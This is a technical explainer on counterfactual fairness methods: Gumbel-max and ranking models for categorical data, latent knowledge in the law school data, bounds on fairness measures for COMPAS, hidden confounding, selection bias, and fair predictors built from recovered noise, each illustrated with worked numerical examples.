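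Suppose the probabilities of manual, office and professional work are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when A = 1, and 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45 when A = 0. For an office worker with A = 1, four models that fit these data give the following probabilities if A had been 0:

| Model | Manual | Office | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| As few changes as possible | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking from manual to professional | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
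| Independent worlds | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

To get the Gumbel-max figure, we first calculate the probability that office work is selected under both values of A. For each category, we divide its probability by that of office work under each value of A and keep the larger ratio. These ratios sum to 5/3 + 1 + 3/2, and the probability is 1 divided by this sum, or 0.24. Dividing by 0.3, the share of office workers when A = 1, gives 0.80.

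The first three models all satisfy counterfactual stability, yet the probability of remaining an office worker ranges from 0.17 to 1. Stability excludes some strange answers but leaves most of the uncertainty. With no assumption at all, the range is 0 to 1. (*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for such bounds when variables have more than two values.)

### What the Gumbel-max model assumes

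Oberst and Sontag knew of no model other than Gumbel-max that satisfied stability and could represent any set of category probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that later researchers found some. It also states that Gumbel-max is the only possibility if each category has a score plus its own independent noise, the category with the highest total is chosen, and the probabilities follow the softmax formula, in which each is proportional to the exponential of its score.

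Independent noise is a strong assumption for a feature such as occupation. It implies that the unmodeled factors that draw a person to office work are unrelated to those that draw them to professional work. If the same ambition or family connections help with both, the ranking model may be more accurate.

In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021) instead train a broader family of models to meet a stated goal, such as estimating counterfactual effects with low variance. This makes the estimates more precise, but the model that produces them can still be wrong.

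The Gumbel-max model also always makes the observed category more likely in the counterfactual than it is for the other group as a whole. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that this makes no sense if a category's meaning changes. In their example, option 2 in a text game means hiding from a bear in one scene and confronting a lion in another. Fairness data can have the same problem, since "top tenth of the class" may describe different achievements at the schools that two groups typically attend.

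Oberst and Sontag's test shows that an incomplete model can also mislead. They used simulated patients with sepsis to compare the treatment given with a computer-generated alternative. For about 10% of patients, the model wrongly predicted that someone who died would probably have lived under the alternative. Because it omitted blood glucose and diabetes, it predicted quick recoveries when treatment stopped. Oberst and Sontag recommend using such counterfactuals to select cases for expert review.

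Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, handle categorical features without a noise equation. They convert each category into a set of proportions that add up to 1, then use optimal transport to match these proportions between groups. The analyst still has to assume that the matching describes what would have happened to each person.

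### A student's knowledge as a latent cause

Sometimes the unknown quantity is a cause that several features share. In the Level 2 model for the law school data, Kusner and colleagues assume that each student has a level of knowledge, K, that is unrelated to race, R, and sex, S. The equations are

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b_G + w_GK K + w_GR R + w_GS S, σ_G)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + w_LK K + w_LR R + w_LS S))

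FYA ~ Normal(w_FK K + w_FR R + w_FS S, 1)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution", and the second number in each normal distribution is its standard deviation. The Poisson distribution is for counts, so it takes only whole values from zero upwards. Its variance equals its mean, so among students with an expected test score of 31, the model implies a standard deviation of about 5.6, which an analyst can check against the data.

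Grades and test scores contain information about K but do not determine it. If m is the applicant's expected grade average and λ the expected test score, both of which depend on K, then the probability density of K given the applicant's record is proportional to

exp(−K²/2) × exp(−(GPA − m)²/2σ_G²) × λ^LSAT exp(−λ)

The first factor is the distribution of knowledge among all students. The other two are larger for values of K that make the applicant's grades and test score likely. First-year law school grades help fit the model but don't appear here because an applicant doesn't have any yet.

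No simple formula gives the mean or spread of this distribution, so Kusner and colleagues use the program Stan to sample from it. Stan moves at random through possible values of K, spending time in each region in proportion to its probability. A histogram of the values it visits approximates the distribution.

Take the earlier applicant with A = 1, a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 33, and suppose that

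m = 3.2 − 0.4A + 0.2K, with σ_G = 0.35

λ = exp(3.6 − 0.17A + 0.1K)

The applicant's knowledge then has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.78. The standard deviation among all students is 1, so two good scores reduce the uncertainty only a little.

To compute counterfactual features, the analyst also has to decide what to do with the variation that knowledge does not explain. If the analyst draws it afresh, the applicant's average counterfactual GPA is 3.2 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 3.28. If the analyst keeps the applicant's own deviation, the counterfactual GPA is 3.5 whatever the value of K, because changing A adds 0.4. The equations above allow either choice because they specify only distributions. The choice matters less for a predictor that uses only K, such as the one Kusner and colleagues train on several draws of K per student.

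### Counts, rounding and capped scores

Each value of a count corresponds to a range of percentiles. Suppose the number of prior arrests has a Poisson distribution with mean 2 when A = 1 and mean 1 when A = 0. Someone with A = 1 and three arrests lies between the 68th and 86th percentiles of their group. In the other group, people between the 37th and 74th percentiles have one arrest, and those between the 74th and 92nd have two. If people keep their percentiles when A changes, this person's counterfactual count is one with probability 0.33 and two with probability 0.67. Subtracting the difference in means would give two, and would give −1 for someone with A = 1 and no arrests.

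Rounding matters only if the steps are large compared with the noise. A recorded test score of 33 could have been anything from 32.5 to 33.5 before rounding, so the residual of 1.2 in the worked example could be anything from 0.7 to 1.7. That range is narrow compared with a standard deviation of 3.9. On a five-point survey question, one step can be as large as the standard deviation, so it is safer to treat the answers as ordered categories.

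When someone scores the maximum on a capped scale, we can recover only a lower limit for their noise. For example, if an applicant with A = 0 has a grade average of 4.0 and a fitted value of 3.2, their noise is at least 0.8. Subtraction treats it as exactly 0.8 and gives a counterfactual average of 3.6, the lowest possible value. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.4, averaging over values above 0.8 gives about 3.75. The cap also lowers the group means, so the equation must be fitted with a method that accounts for it.

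### Bounding a fairness measure

Plecko and Bareinboim prove that when A affects the outcome through other features, the data and the causal graph never determine the measures on which counterfactual fairness is based, even without hidden common causes. They also question whether anyone can use these measures to detect bias in practice. An additive-noise model avoids the problem only by adding assumptions about the equations.

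*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) estimates a range for the counterfactual fairness measure instead of a single value. The method requires every observed variable to have a limited number of values, but it assumes no particular equation or noise distribution.

It works because the noise matters only through its effects on those variables. In the internship example, U could be any number between 0 and 1, but there were only four types of applicant. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) uses the same idea for larger graphs. Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of noise states can also represent a fairness measure. For four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden common causes, 17 states per noise term are enough.

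The method starts with random equations and equal probabilities for the noise states. In each round, it draws a state for each person from those that fit their record, revises the equations and probabilities to match, and calculates the fairness measure. Rho and colleagues discard the first 2,000 rounds, keep the next 4,000 and report the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 people, these 95% intervals contained the true values of all three measures tested.

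They then applied the method to COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. For female defendants, these are the estimated changes in the probability of a high score if they had been male:

| Prior offences | Charge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | Misdemeanour | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| 2 or fewer | Felony | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| More than 2 | Misdemeanour | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| More than 2 | Felony | −0.41 to −0.02 |

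Each interval is about 0.4 wide, and two of them include zero. An auditor could conclude that sex affects some defendants' scores, in opposite directions for different defendants, but could not tell by how much.

The estimated effect of race is exactly zero for every defendant, although high scores are 25 percentage points more common among African-American defendants than among others. The effect is zero because the causal graph has no path from race to the score. Rho and colleagues obtained the graph by combining an algorithm's output with their own judgement, and they attribute the gap to hidden common causes. Bounding removes the assumptions about the noise, but the result still depends on the graph. An auditor who believes that race affects arrests, and therefore the number of prior offences, would need a different graph and could get a different answer.

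The intervals also depend on the prior probabilities the method assigns to different models. Where several models fit the data equally well, more data cannot correct a poor prior. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case, which gives a wider but safer range.

### Testing an additive-noise method on discrete data

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, tested what happens when a method built for additive noise meets discrete data. They trained a neural network on simulated additive-noise models to predict a person's counterfactual outcome from a dataset and that person's record, without a causal graph. They then applied it to three simulated datasets that included yes-or-no or categorical variables. The table gives the typical error:

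| Dataset | Their network | Best of seven other methods | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large backdoor, binary treatment | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Mixed confounding | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Mixed Simpson | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The network had the smallest error each time, but the true counterfactuals came from simulators. Each simulator has to use one of the many noise equations that would produce the same data, and a different equation could have given a different ranking.

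Han and colleagues also predicted whether parts from a simulated factory would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed them together with a different force. They counted any prediction above 0.5 as a pass. At the lower of two forces, the network was right about 98% of the time on both versions of the simulation, while assuming that each part's result would stay the same was right 93% and 94% of the time. At the higher force, the network was right every time, probably because all the parts had the same result at that force, in which case there was no individual noise to recover.

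High accuracy of this kind is not enough for a fairness audit. In the internship example, subtraction gives applicants with A = 1 counterfactual values of 0.3 or 1.3. A cut-off of 0.5 turns these into 0 and 1, so each applicant keeps their actual value. If the threshold model is true, this is correct for 70% of these applicants. But their internship rate stays at 30% when it should rise to 60%, so an auditor would conclude that A had no effect on internships.

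## Noise that depends on the protected attribute

The data show a gap between the groups and scatter within each group. Every method so far treats the gap as the effect of A and the scatter as noise, which is correct only if the noise is unrelated to A.

Suppose the gap in average grades is 0.4, as in the worked example, but A lowers grades by only 0.3. The other 0.1 arises because the parents of people with A = 1 more often lived near poorly funded schools, which is not an effect of A in the model. The noise averages 0 when A = 0 and −0.1 when A = 1. The applicant with A = 1 and a grade average of 3.1 has true noise of 3.1 − 2.9 = 0.2 and a true counterfactual average of 3.4. Subtracting the group mean of 2.8 instead gives noise of 0.3 and a counterfactual average of 3.5.

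In general, a regression that includes A returns

Û = U − E[U | A]

where E[U | A] is the average noise in the person's group. The residuals average zero in both groups however far apart the true averages are, so residual tests cannot reveal the difference.

A predictor that uses only recovered noise can therefore be unfair. Let Ŷ = λÛ. If A changed to 0, this applicant's grade average would rise to 3.4, and subtracting the fitted value of 3.2 would give recovered noise of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The prediction would fall by 0.1λ.

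Here the noise differs with A because a hidden variable affects both A and grades. It can also differ because of how people entered the dataset.

### Hidden causes shared by two features

Kilbertus and colleagues study a related problem, in which two features share a hidden cause. Private tutoring, for example, might raise both grades and test scores. Their model represents such a cause as a correlation, p, between the two features' noise terms.

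They compare two models of the law school data, both with arrows from A to grades, from A to test scores and from grades to test scores. Model A (the letter does not refer to the attribute) is the analyst's guess, in which the noise terms are independent. Model B adds the correlation p and stands in for the truth. To find out how unfair a predictor built with Model A would be if Model B were correct, they do the following:

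1. Fit Model A, recover both noise terms and train a predictor on them.
2. Fit Model B to the same data, with the correlation fixed at p.
3. Use Model B to compute each person's noise and counterfactual features.
4. Recover the noise from those counterfactual features using Model A's equations.
5. Give the predictor the noise from step 1 and then the noise from step 4, square the difference between its two outputs, and average over everyone.

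They call the result counterfactual unfairness. If Model A were correct, steps 1 and 4 would give the same noise and the result would be zero.

In step 2, with r_G and r_L for a person's two residuals, the quantity to minimise is the sum over all people of

[r_G²/σ_G² − 2p r_G r_L/(σ_G σ_L) + r_L²/σ_L²] / (1 − p²)

plus a penalty on the weights and a term that stops the standard deviations from growing without limit. When p is 0 the middle term vanishes, which leaves the sum of squares for Model A.

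With these arrows the data cannot determine p, so Kilbertus and colleagues repeat the procedure for many values of p and plot the results. This is a sensitivity analysis, a technique they trace to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. An analyst can choose a plausible correlation and see how much unfairness results, or choose an unacceptable level of unfairness and ask experts whether the correlation needed to produce it is plausible.

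With more features, there are too many combinations of correlations to try. The analyst instead sets a limit on the size of each correlation and uses a gradient-based search to look for the combination with the greatest unfairness. Setting every correlation to the limit may be impossible. If one noise term has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated with each other. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, calculates that if those two are uncorrelated, the first can have a correlation of at most 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both. The search can still return an impossible combination, so the analyst should check the result.

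### When a shared cause does harm

The harm from correlated noise depends on which arrows the analyst includes in the causal graph. Suppose first that A affects test scores only through grades, so that L = 10 + 8G + U_L, and that U_G and U_L have a correlation of 0.41. The analyst knows the arrows and regresses L on G alone. With two groups of equal size and the standard deviations used earlier (0.4 for U_G and 3.9 for U_L), the fitted slope is 11.2 instead of 8, because people with high grades also tend to have high U_L.

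Changing A from 1 to 0 raises grades by 0.4 and test scores by 3.2. The fitted equation implies a rise of 4.48 in test scores, so the recovered noise falls by 1.28 points. If each point of recovered noise adds 0.05 to the predicted first-year average, everyone's prediction changes by 0.064. The measure of unfairness is the square of this change, about 0.004. But in this case the analyst can detect the problem, because the residuals differ between the groups by the same 1.28 points.

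Now suppose that A also affects test scores directly, and that the regression gives the equation from the worked example, L = 10 + 8G − 3A. If the correlation were 0.38, each grade point would add only 4 test points and the direct effect of A would be −4.6, which is consistent with the data. Changing A to 0 would then raise the applicant's score by 4.6 directly and by 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 through grades. The total is still 6.2, so the counterfactual score is still 39.2.

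The errors cancel whenever the two noise terms are jointly independent of A and the regression for test scores includes both A and grades in a sufficiently flexible form. In Model A, the estimated effect of grades includes some of the noise in test scores, but that noise stays fixed when A changes, so the counterfactual is unaffected. However, the correlation between the noise terms changes how the effect is divided between paths. An analyst who regards the path through grades as fair would remove 3 points under one model and 4.6 under the other.

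### The law school and NHS results

On the law school data, Kilbertus and colleagues found that unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspected that a small misspecification caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the second. Negative correlations raised unfairness less than positive ones. The National Health Service staff survey, with three correlated noise terms, gave a similar curve.

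Both models include every possible arrow from earlier variables to later ones, so by the argument above, fitting them without a penalty should give zero unfairness at every correlation. The penalty is therefore a likely source of the measured unfairness. To fit the same data at a different correlation, Model B needs different weights, such as a slope of 4 instead of 8. The penalty shrinks those weights by different amounts, so the two models give different estimates of the gap between the groups. The curves are therefore weak evidence about how much harm hidden causes do in either dataset.

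Kilbertus and colleagues also report that two ordinary predictors, one trained on all the variables and the other on all except A, were more unfair than the noise-based predictor at every correlation. But they measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness differently, as the average squared distance between their predictions and the noise-based predictor's on the real data. That distance does not measure how much a prediction would change if A changed. A predictor that gave everyone the same score would be perfectly fair by the counterfactual definition but could be far from the noise-based predictor. A like-for-like comparison would give the ordinary predictors Model B's counterfactual features and measure how much their own predictions change.

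### Hidden causes shared with the protected attribute

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that this method allows only features to share hidden causes. Their own method covers hidden causes that A shares with the outcome, with a feature that A affects, or with a background variable. In their main example, a model predicts prison sentences, and the data omit each defendant's family background, housing and birthplace.

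They limit the strength of the hidden cause with a parameter, Γ, that is at least 1. If the two groups are equally large, Γ = 2 means that a hidden factor can be at most twice as common in one group as in the other. At Γ = 1, it is equally common in both. For each value of Γ, they calculate the largest and smallest effects of A along each path, given the data, and they can train a predictor to keep the worst-case effect small.

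On simulated data in which A and the outcome shared a hidden cause, the bounds on the direct effect were 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary predictor, 0.05 to 0.06 for one trained to be fair assuming no hidden causes, and 0.00 to 0.01 for the paper's predictor. On a survey of US prison inmates, an ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while the paper's model predicted similar lengths. Nobody knows the true effects in the survey, so only the simulation tests the bounds. The method does not assume additive noise, but it also does not recover anyone's noise or counterfactual features.

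A finding of unfairness can hold even under strong hidden confounding. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes an audit with a compliance threshold of 0.05. At the strongest level of hidden confounding considered, the lower end of the 95% interval was still about 0.21, so the finding of non-compliance did not change.

Data can also contradict a claim of fairness even when the hidden causes are unrestricted. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) considers whether sex affected admission other than through applicants' choice of department. It proves that a valid test of this path-specific form of fairness is also a valid test of certain inequalities for instrumental variables, even when hidden causes affect both the choice of department and the admission decision.

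An extreme example shows how such an inequality works. Suppose 70% of women apply to a department and get in, while 60% of men apply to it and are rejected. If sex affects admission only through choice of department and is unrelated to the hidden causes, then at least 70% of all people would get in if they applied, and at least 60% would be rejected. These shares total more than 100%, so the assumptions can't both be true. Data that satisfy the inequalities are compatible with fairness but do not establish it.

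The remedy is simpler if the analyst has measured the common cause. Silva stresses that counterfactual fairness allows A to have causes in the model. For example, an analyst who knows the parents' neighbourhood can add it to each feature's regression. The noise then only needs to be independent of A among people from similar neighbourhoods. Whether a predictor may use the neighbourhood itself is a separate value judgement.

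### Selected samples

Noise that is unrelated to A in the population can be related to it in the dataset. Suppose test scores average 34 when A = 0 and 30 when A = 1, with noise spread evenly between −6 and 6 in both groups. Only people who score at least 32 apply to law school, and the dataset contains only applicants.

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the population | 34 | 30 |
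| Average noise in the population | 0 | 0 |
| Share who apply | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Range of applicants' scores | 32 to 40 | 32 to 36 |
| Applicants' average score | 36 | 34 |
| Applicants' average noise | 2 | 4 |

An applicant with A = 1 and a score of 34 has noise of 4, and would have scored 38 if A had been 0. The analyst sees a gap of only 2 between the groups' mean scores, so subtraction gives a counterfactual score of 36. The applicant's residual is zero, the same as that of an average applicant with A = 0, because subtracting each group's mean removes the difference in noise.

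The residuals have a wider range when A = 0, so the analyst might try a location-scale model or percentile matching. Both methods still give 36 for this applicant, because the applicant is at both the mean and the median of their group.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that problems of this kind are common in fairness research. They start from two usual assumptions: the noise terms are independent, and A has no cause in the model and no hidden cause in common with the features. Together these imply that

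X_a is independent of A, for every value a

where X_a is the features a person would have if A were a. This property is called ignorability. It means that if people with A = 1 had instead had A = 0, they would as a group look just like the people who really have A = 0. A randomised trial has this property because chance decides who gets the treatment.

Nothing comparable happens when people apply to law school. For sex, ignorability would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college, taken the admission test and applied, and their results would have matched those of the women who did apply. Fawkes and colleagues ask readers to consider the same claim for the 1950s, when many male applicants would not have gone to college if they had been born female.

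### The condition on selection

Fawkes and colleagues accept ignorability for birth sex in the population as a whole and work out when it also holds in a dataset. Let S be 1 for people in the dataset, and let S_a be the value S would take if the attribute were a. Ignorability holds in the dataset only if, for every set of features x that occurs in group a,

P(S_a = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S_a' = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a')

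Suppose 2% of women and 4% of men apply to law school. A woman whose grades and test score give her a 10% chance of applying is five times as likely to apply as the average woman. The condition requires that if she had been male, she would have been five times as likely to apply as the average man, a 20% chance.

A census of the whole population or a random sample of it satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the condition holds only if the different influences on selection balance exactly, which Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect in law school applications.

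The condition also leads to a test. In this example, a woman with a 60% chance of applying would need a 120% chance as a man, which is impossible. Finding any type of woman with more than a 50% chance of applying would therefore show that no model with independent noise gives the right counterfactuals.

For the Adult census data, Fawkes and colleagues put the limit at 0.475, because women make up 33% of the records but 50.9% of the population. The dataset includes everyone in the census who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours. Any woman who met the rules was certain to be included, so the data fail the test. Plečko and Meinshausen matched the ages of men and women because sex is related to age in these data, and selection may also explain that relation.

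For the law school data, the limit is 0.789 according to the calculation in the paper's appendix, although its main table gives 0.753. The data would fail the test only if some type of woman entered the dataset more than 79% of the time, and Fawkes and colleagues do not identify such a type. They warn that passing the test is not good evidence for the model.

If the condition fails, a predictor based on the recovered noise still satisfies demographic parity within the dataset, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that it has no further causal guarantee. In the test score example, parity is even a sign of error, because applicants with A = 1 have higher true noise on average and a predictor that rewarded true noise would favour them.

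Fawkes and colleagues consider two narrower interpretations of the counterfactuals. In the first, the comparison covers only people who would have applied whatever their sex, but nobody can tell who they are. In the second, sex changes at the moment of application, but grades and test scores already exist by then and should not change.

They leave race out of this analysis because they doubt that ignorability holds for it even in the whole population. A child's race is associated from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, all of which can affect later grades.

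### The disability example

Fawkes and colleagues also describe a law school applicant with a disability that halves the time available for study. Someone who still applies with good results is probably exceptional and would have done exceptionally well without the disability. But if their results are average among applicants with the disability, the model's counterfactual version of them resembles an average applicant without it.

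Silva finds this puzzling. If the disability can only lower scores, an applicant with it who scores 34 would have scored at least 34 without it, and an applicant without it who scores 34 would have scored at most 34 with it. A predictor that increases with both the actual and the counterfactual score therefore ranks the first applicant at least as high as the second.

Both arguments are right in the test score example if A = 1 represents the disability, because they involve different comparisons. Subtraction gives the first applicant a counterfactual score of 36, which is 2 points of credit compared with the second applicant, as Silva says. But the correct score is 38, which is 4 points of credit. A score of 38 would put the first applicant in the top quarter of applicants without the disability, whereas 36 puts them in the middle. A counterfactually fair predictor can give credit for overcoming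 a disadvantage, but selection can make the estimated credit too small.

Silva agrees that selection matters and thinks Fawkes and colleagues could have gone further, because the way people enter a dataset often changes between training a model and using it.

### Correcting for selection

The best remedy is data from a wider population. In the test score example, an analyst who knew the population averages of 34 and 30 could subtract those instead of the applicants' averages and recover everyone's noise exactly. A testing organisation's published averages for each group could be used this way, although test takers are also a selected group.

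The analyst must therefore decide which population matters. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, give the example of a company with such a bad reputation that women know not to apply. Its hiring might look fair among applicants but not among everyone qualified for the job. They judge that 85% of 14 standard fairness datasets have some selection bias. They also calculate how far common fairness measures could be wrong if a given share of the population is missing. Demographic parity was the most robust. On the Adult data, the worst-case violation of equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, reached the largest possible value with 5% of people missing and 5% of outcomes wrongly recorded.

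Without wider data, the analyst can model how people entered the dataset. If the analyst knows that the cut-off is 32 and that the noise is spread evenly over the same range in both groups, the true gap is the difference between the groups' highest scores, 40 and 36, because the cut-off does not affect them. This gives a gap of 4. Regression methods for truncated data also model the cut-off, but with other noise distributions. Their results depend heavily on the assumed shape of the noise, which the analyst cannot check for the missing people.

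Recent theory helps most when selection does not depend on the outcome. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) covers cases in which selection depends on the treatment and on background variables. In these cases, unselected data on those variables can be enough to identify an average effect. If selection depends on the outcome, identification requires further restrictions on the distributions. Recovering noise from test scores usually falls into this harder case, because the test score is the outcome of A and also affects who applies.

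*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) notes that even a randomised trial remains biased if it takes place within a selected group.

Ordinary prediction can be less vulnerable to selection than noise recovery is. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), if selection depends only on A and the features, and the features predict the outcome the same way in every group, the best predictor from the selected sample is also right for the whole population. An analyst could therefore have an accurate model of first-year grades and still recover the wrong noise from the same students' test scores.

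### A sensitivity curve for the noise gap

When no correction is possible, the analyst can still report how much the results depend on the assumption. Let δ be the average noise when A = 0 minus the average noise when A = 1. The observed gap between the groups is then the effect of A plus δ, whether δ comes from a hidden common cause or from selection. For the applicant with a grade average of 3.1, the counterfactual average is

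3.1 + 0.4 − δ

In the example of poorly funded schools, δ is 0.1 and the answer is 3.4. In the test score example, δ is −2, so the true effect is 4 points instead of the observed 2.

For a predictor Ŷ = λÛ, changing A shifts everyone's prediction by |λδ|. If λ = 0.5 and a school tolerates changes of up to 0.1 in the predicted first-year average, the predictor is acceptable when δ is between −0.2 and 0.2. The upper limit is half the observed gap in grades, so the school has to judge whether hidden causes could plausibly account for half the gap. At the lower limit, A would actually lower grades by 0.6, with selection hiding a third of the effect.

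Comparison with a measured factor can help with this judgement. If adding parents' education to the regression reduces the gap in grades from 0.4 to 0.35, a hidden common cause would need to explain four times as much of the original gap as parents' education does to reach the upper limit. The comparison works only if parents' education is not an effect of A. It is also of little use for judging selection, where a better guide is how much the gap changes when the analyst adds data on people who did not apply.

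## Building a predictor from the recovered noise

Once the analyst has recovered everyone's noise, training a predictor on it is ordinary machine learning. Kusner and colleagues call their procedure FairLearning:

1. For each person in the training data, recover the noise terms from X and A.
2. Set aside A and all its descendants. Keep the noise and any observed features that A does not affect.
3. Fit a model that predicts Y from what remains, with any method and any measure of error.
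4. For a new applicant, recover the noise with the same equations and apply the fitted model.

Step 1 should not use Y, because a new applicant has no outcome yet. It does use A, so the school has to know each applicant's race or sex even though the model in step 3 never receives it.

For the applicant in the worked example, the recovered noise is 0.3 for grades and 1.2 for the test score. Suppose step 3 gives

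Ŷ = 0.5U_G + 0.1U_L

The prediction is 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27. If A changed from 1 to 0, the applicant's features would rise to 3.5 and 39.2, but subtraction would give the same two noise values, so the prediction would still be 0.27.

By contrast, a predictor that ignores A but uses the features, 0.5G + 0.05L, gives 3.20 for the applicant's actual features and 3.71 for the counterfactual ones. The two predictors have different scales, so only the change within each one matters. In terms of the noise, this predictor equals 2.87 + 0.9U_G + 0.05U_L when A = 1 and 3.38 + 0.9U_G + 0.05U_L when A = 0, so changing A from 1 to 0 raises everyone's prediction by 0.51.

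### When the noise is uncertain

If abduction gives a distribution, as it does for a student's knowledge in the Level 2 model, FairLearning draws several noise values for each person and trains on all of them, each paired with that person's outcome. For a new applicant, it averages the predictions over the draws.

Averaging the predictions over draws of the noise can give a different result from predicting once from the average noise. The applicant's knowledge had a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.78. If a model predicts success only for students with knowledge above 1, its prediction for this applicant is 0 at the mean but averages about 0.23 over the draws.

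Training on draws that do not use Y also flattens the fitted relationship, because each draw contains random variation unrelated to the student's outcome. If the draws had a standard deviation of 0.78 for each student and 1 across all students, the fitted slope would be only 1 − 0.78², or 39%, of the true one. In a linear model, training on each student's average knowledge avoids the problem.

### When ordinary regression is enough

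In the red car example, a regression on both X and A turned out to be counterfactually fair. The general derivation shows why, and when the same shortcut fails. Let

X = αA + βU

Y = γU

with U independent of A, and write v_A and v_U for the two variances. Least squares chooses the coefficients λ_X and λ_A so that the errors are uncorrelated with both A and X:

λ_X α v_A + λ_A v_A = 0

λ_X (α²v_A + β²v_U) + λ_A α v_A = βγ v_U

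The right side of the first equation is zero because A and Y are uncorrelated. That equation gives λ_A = −αλ_X, and substituting this into the second gives λ_X = γ/β. The prediction is therefore

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

Now let A and X also affect the outcome, so that Y = γU + θX + ηA. Replacing X with its equation gives

Y = (γ + βθ)U + (αθ + η)A

The regression on X and A reproduces this exactly, so changing A from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by αθ + η, which is the total effect of A on Y. The shortcut works only if that effect is zero. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the failure with arrest records, where race affects which neighbourhood people live in and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests. (Their printed coefficient on U in this case is wrong, but the conclusion is right.)

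A standard result about least squares, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, leads to a simple check. With a binary A, the fitted value from a regression on X and A is

(average outcome in the person's group) + λ_X × (the person's residual for X)

The second part uses only the recovered noise. The first part is the same for everyone only if the groups have the same average outcome, which anyone can check in the data.

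*Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (Rehill, 2023) builds a predictor on this theorem. The method subtracts group averages from both the features and the outcome Y, predicts the outcome residuals from the feature residuals, and then adds the same constant to every prediction to restore a familiar scale. Any regression method can estimate the averages, provided it computes residuals on held-out data. With least squares, the slopes are the same as in FairLearning, but removing the group gap from Y first leaves less scatter in the data used to estimate them.

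Rehill assumes that the effects of A and the other features on the outcome add up, so an extra grade point has the same effect in both groups. If this is false, the predictor is less accurate but still uses only residuals. Rehill also argues that the method needs no assumption about hidden causes because its purpose is prediction. Equal group averages don't require such an assumption, but counterfactual fairness does, because it fails when the noise depends on A.

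### Accuracy on the law school data

Kusner and colleagues trained four predictors of first-year law school grades on 80% of the students and measured their typical errors (root mean squared errors) on the rest:

| Inputs | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Grades, test score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Grades and test score | 0.894 |
| Residuals (Level 3) | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge (Level 2) | 0.929 |

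Replacing all the features with residuals raises the typical error by 5%. The residuals predict better than estimated knowledge does, as expected if they keep more of the school's information about each student.

Some of the lost accuracy is deliberate. If discrimination or hardship lowers the first-year grades of students with A = 1, a fair predictor will overestimate their grades. Silva takes seriously the objection that this may not help an applicant, because the obstacles that lowered the test score may continue after admission. Silva answers that institutions should carry more of the risk, for example by making it easy for a struggling student to transfer to a programme better suited to their situation.

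The paper has less evidence on fairness than on accuracy. Kusner and colleagues assumed the Level 2 model was true, used it to simulate students with their actual race and sex and with one of these changed, and plotted the distribution of predicted grades in each case. They did this only for the two predictors that use grades and test scores directly. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the one that did not use race and sex as inputs. Changing sex hardly shifted them, because sex has almost no effect on grades or test scores in the fitted model.

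The plots include no test of the two predictors meant to be fair. Testing the residual-based one would have been useful because the Level 2 model is not additive. Under the Level 2 equations, with the numbers used earlier, a student whose knowledge is one standard deviation above average has an expected test score residual of 3.7 points when A = 0 and 3.1 when A = 1. So if Level 2 is true, the Level 3 predictor is slightly unfair.

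### Combining actual and counterfactual features

Some analysts would prefer to keep grades and test scores, or already have a model that uses them. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, combine each person's actual feature values with their counterfactual ones, using a function whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, such as the average. The predictor then uses the result together with the recovered noise.

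The applicant's grade averages are 3.1 and 3.5, with a mean of 3.3, and the test scores are 33 and 39.2, with a mean of 36.1. If A changed, the actual and counterfactual values would swap and the means would stay the same. Any predictor trained on these means is therefore counterfactually fair if the causal model is right.

In an additive-noise model, the mixed features contain no information beyond the noise, although Zuo and colleagues present them as a way to use information that a noise-only predictor throws away. The average of 3.3 is 3.0 + U_G, and the average of 36.1 is 32.5 + 8U_G + U_L. More generally, whenever A and X determine the noise, the mixed features are functions of the noise. They can still help a simple predictor by putting the same information in a more convenient form, for example when a feature is a nonlinear function of the noise that a linear predictor could not learn.

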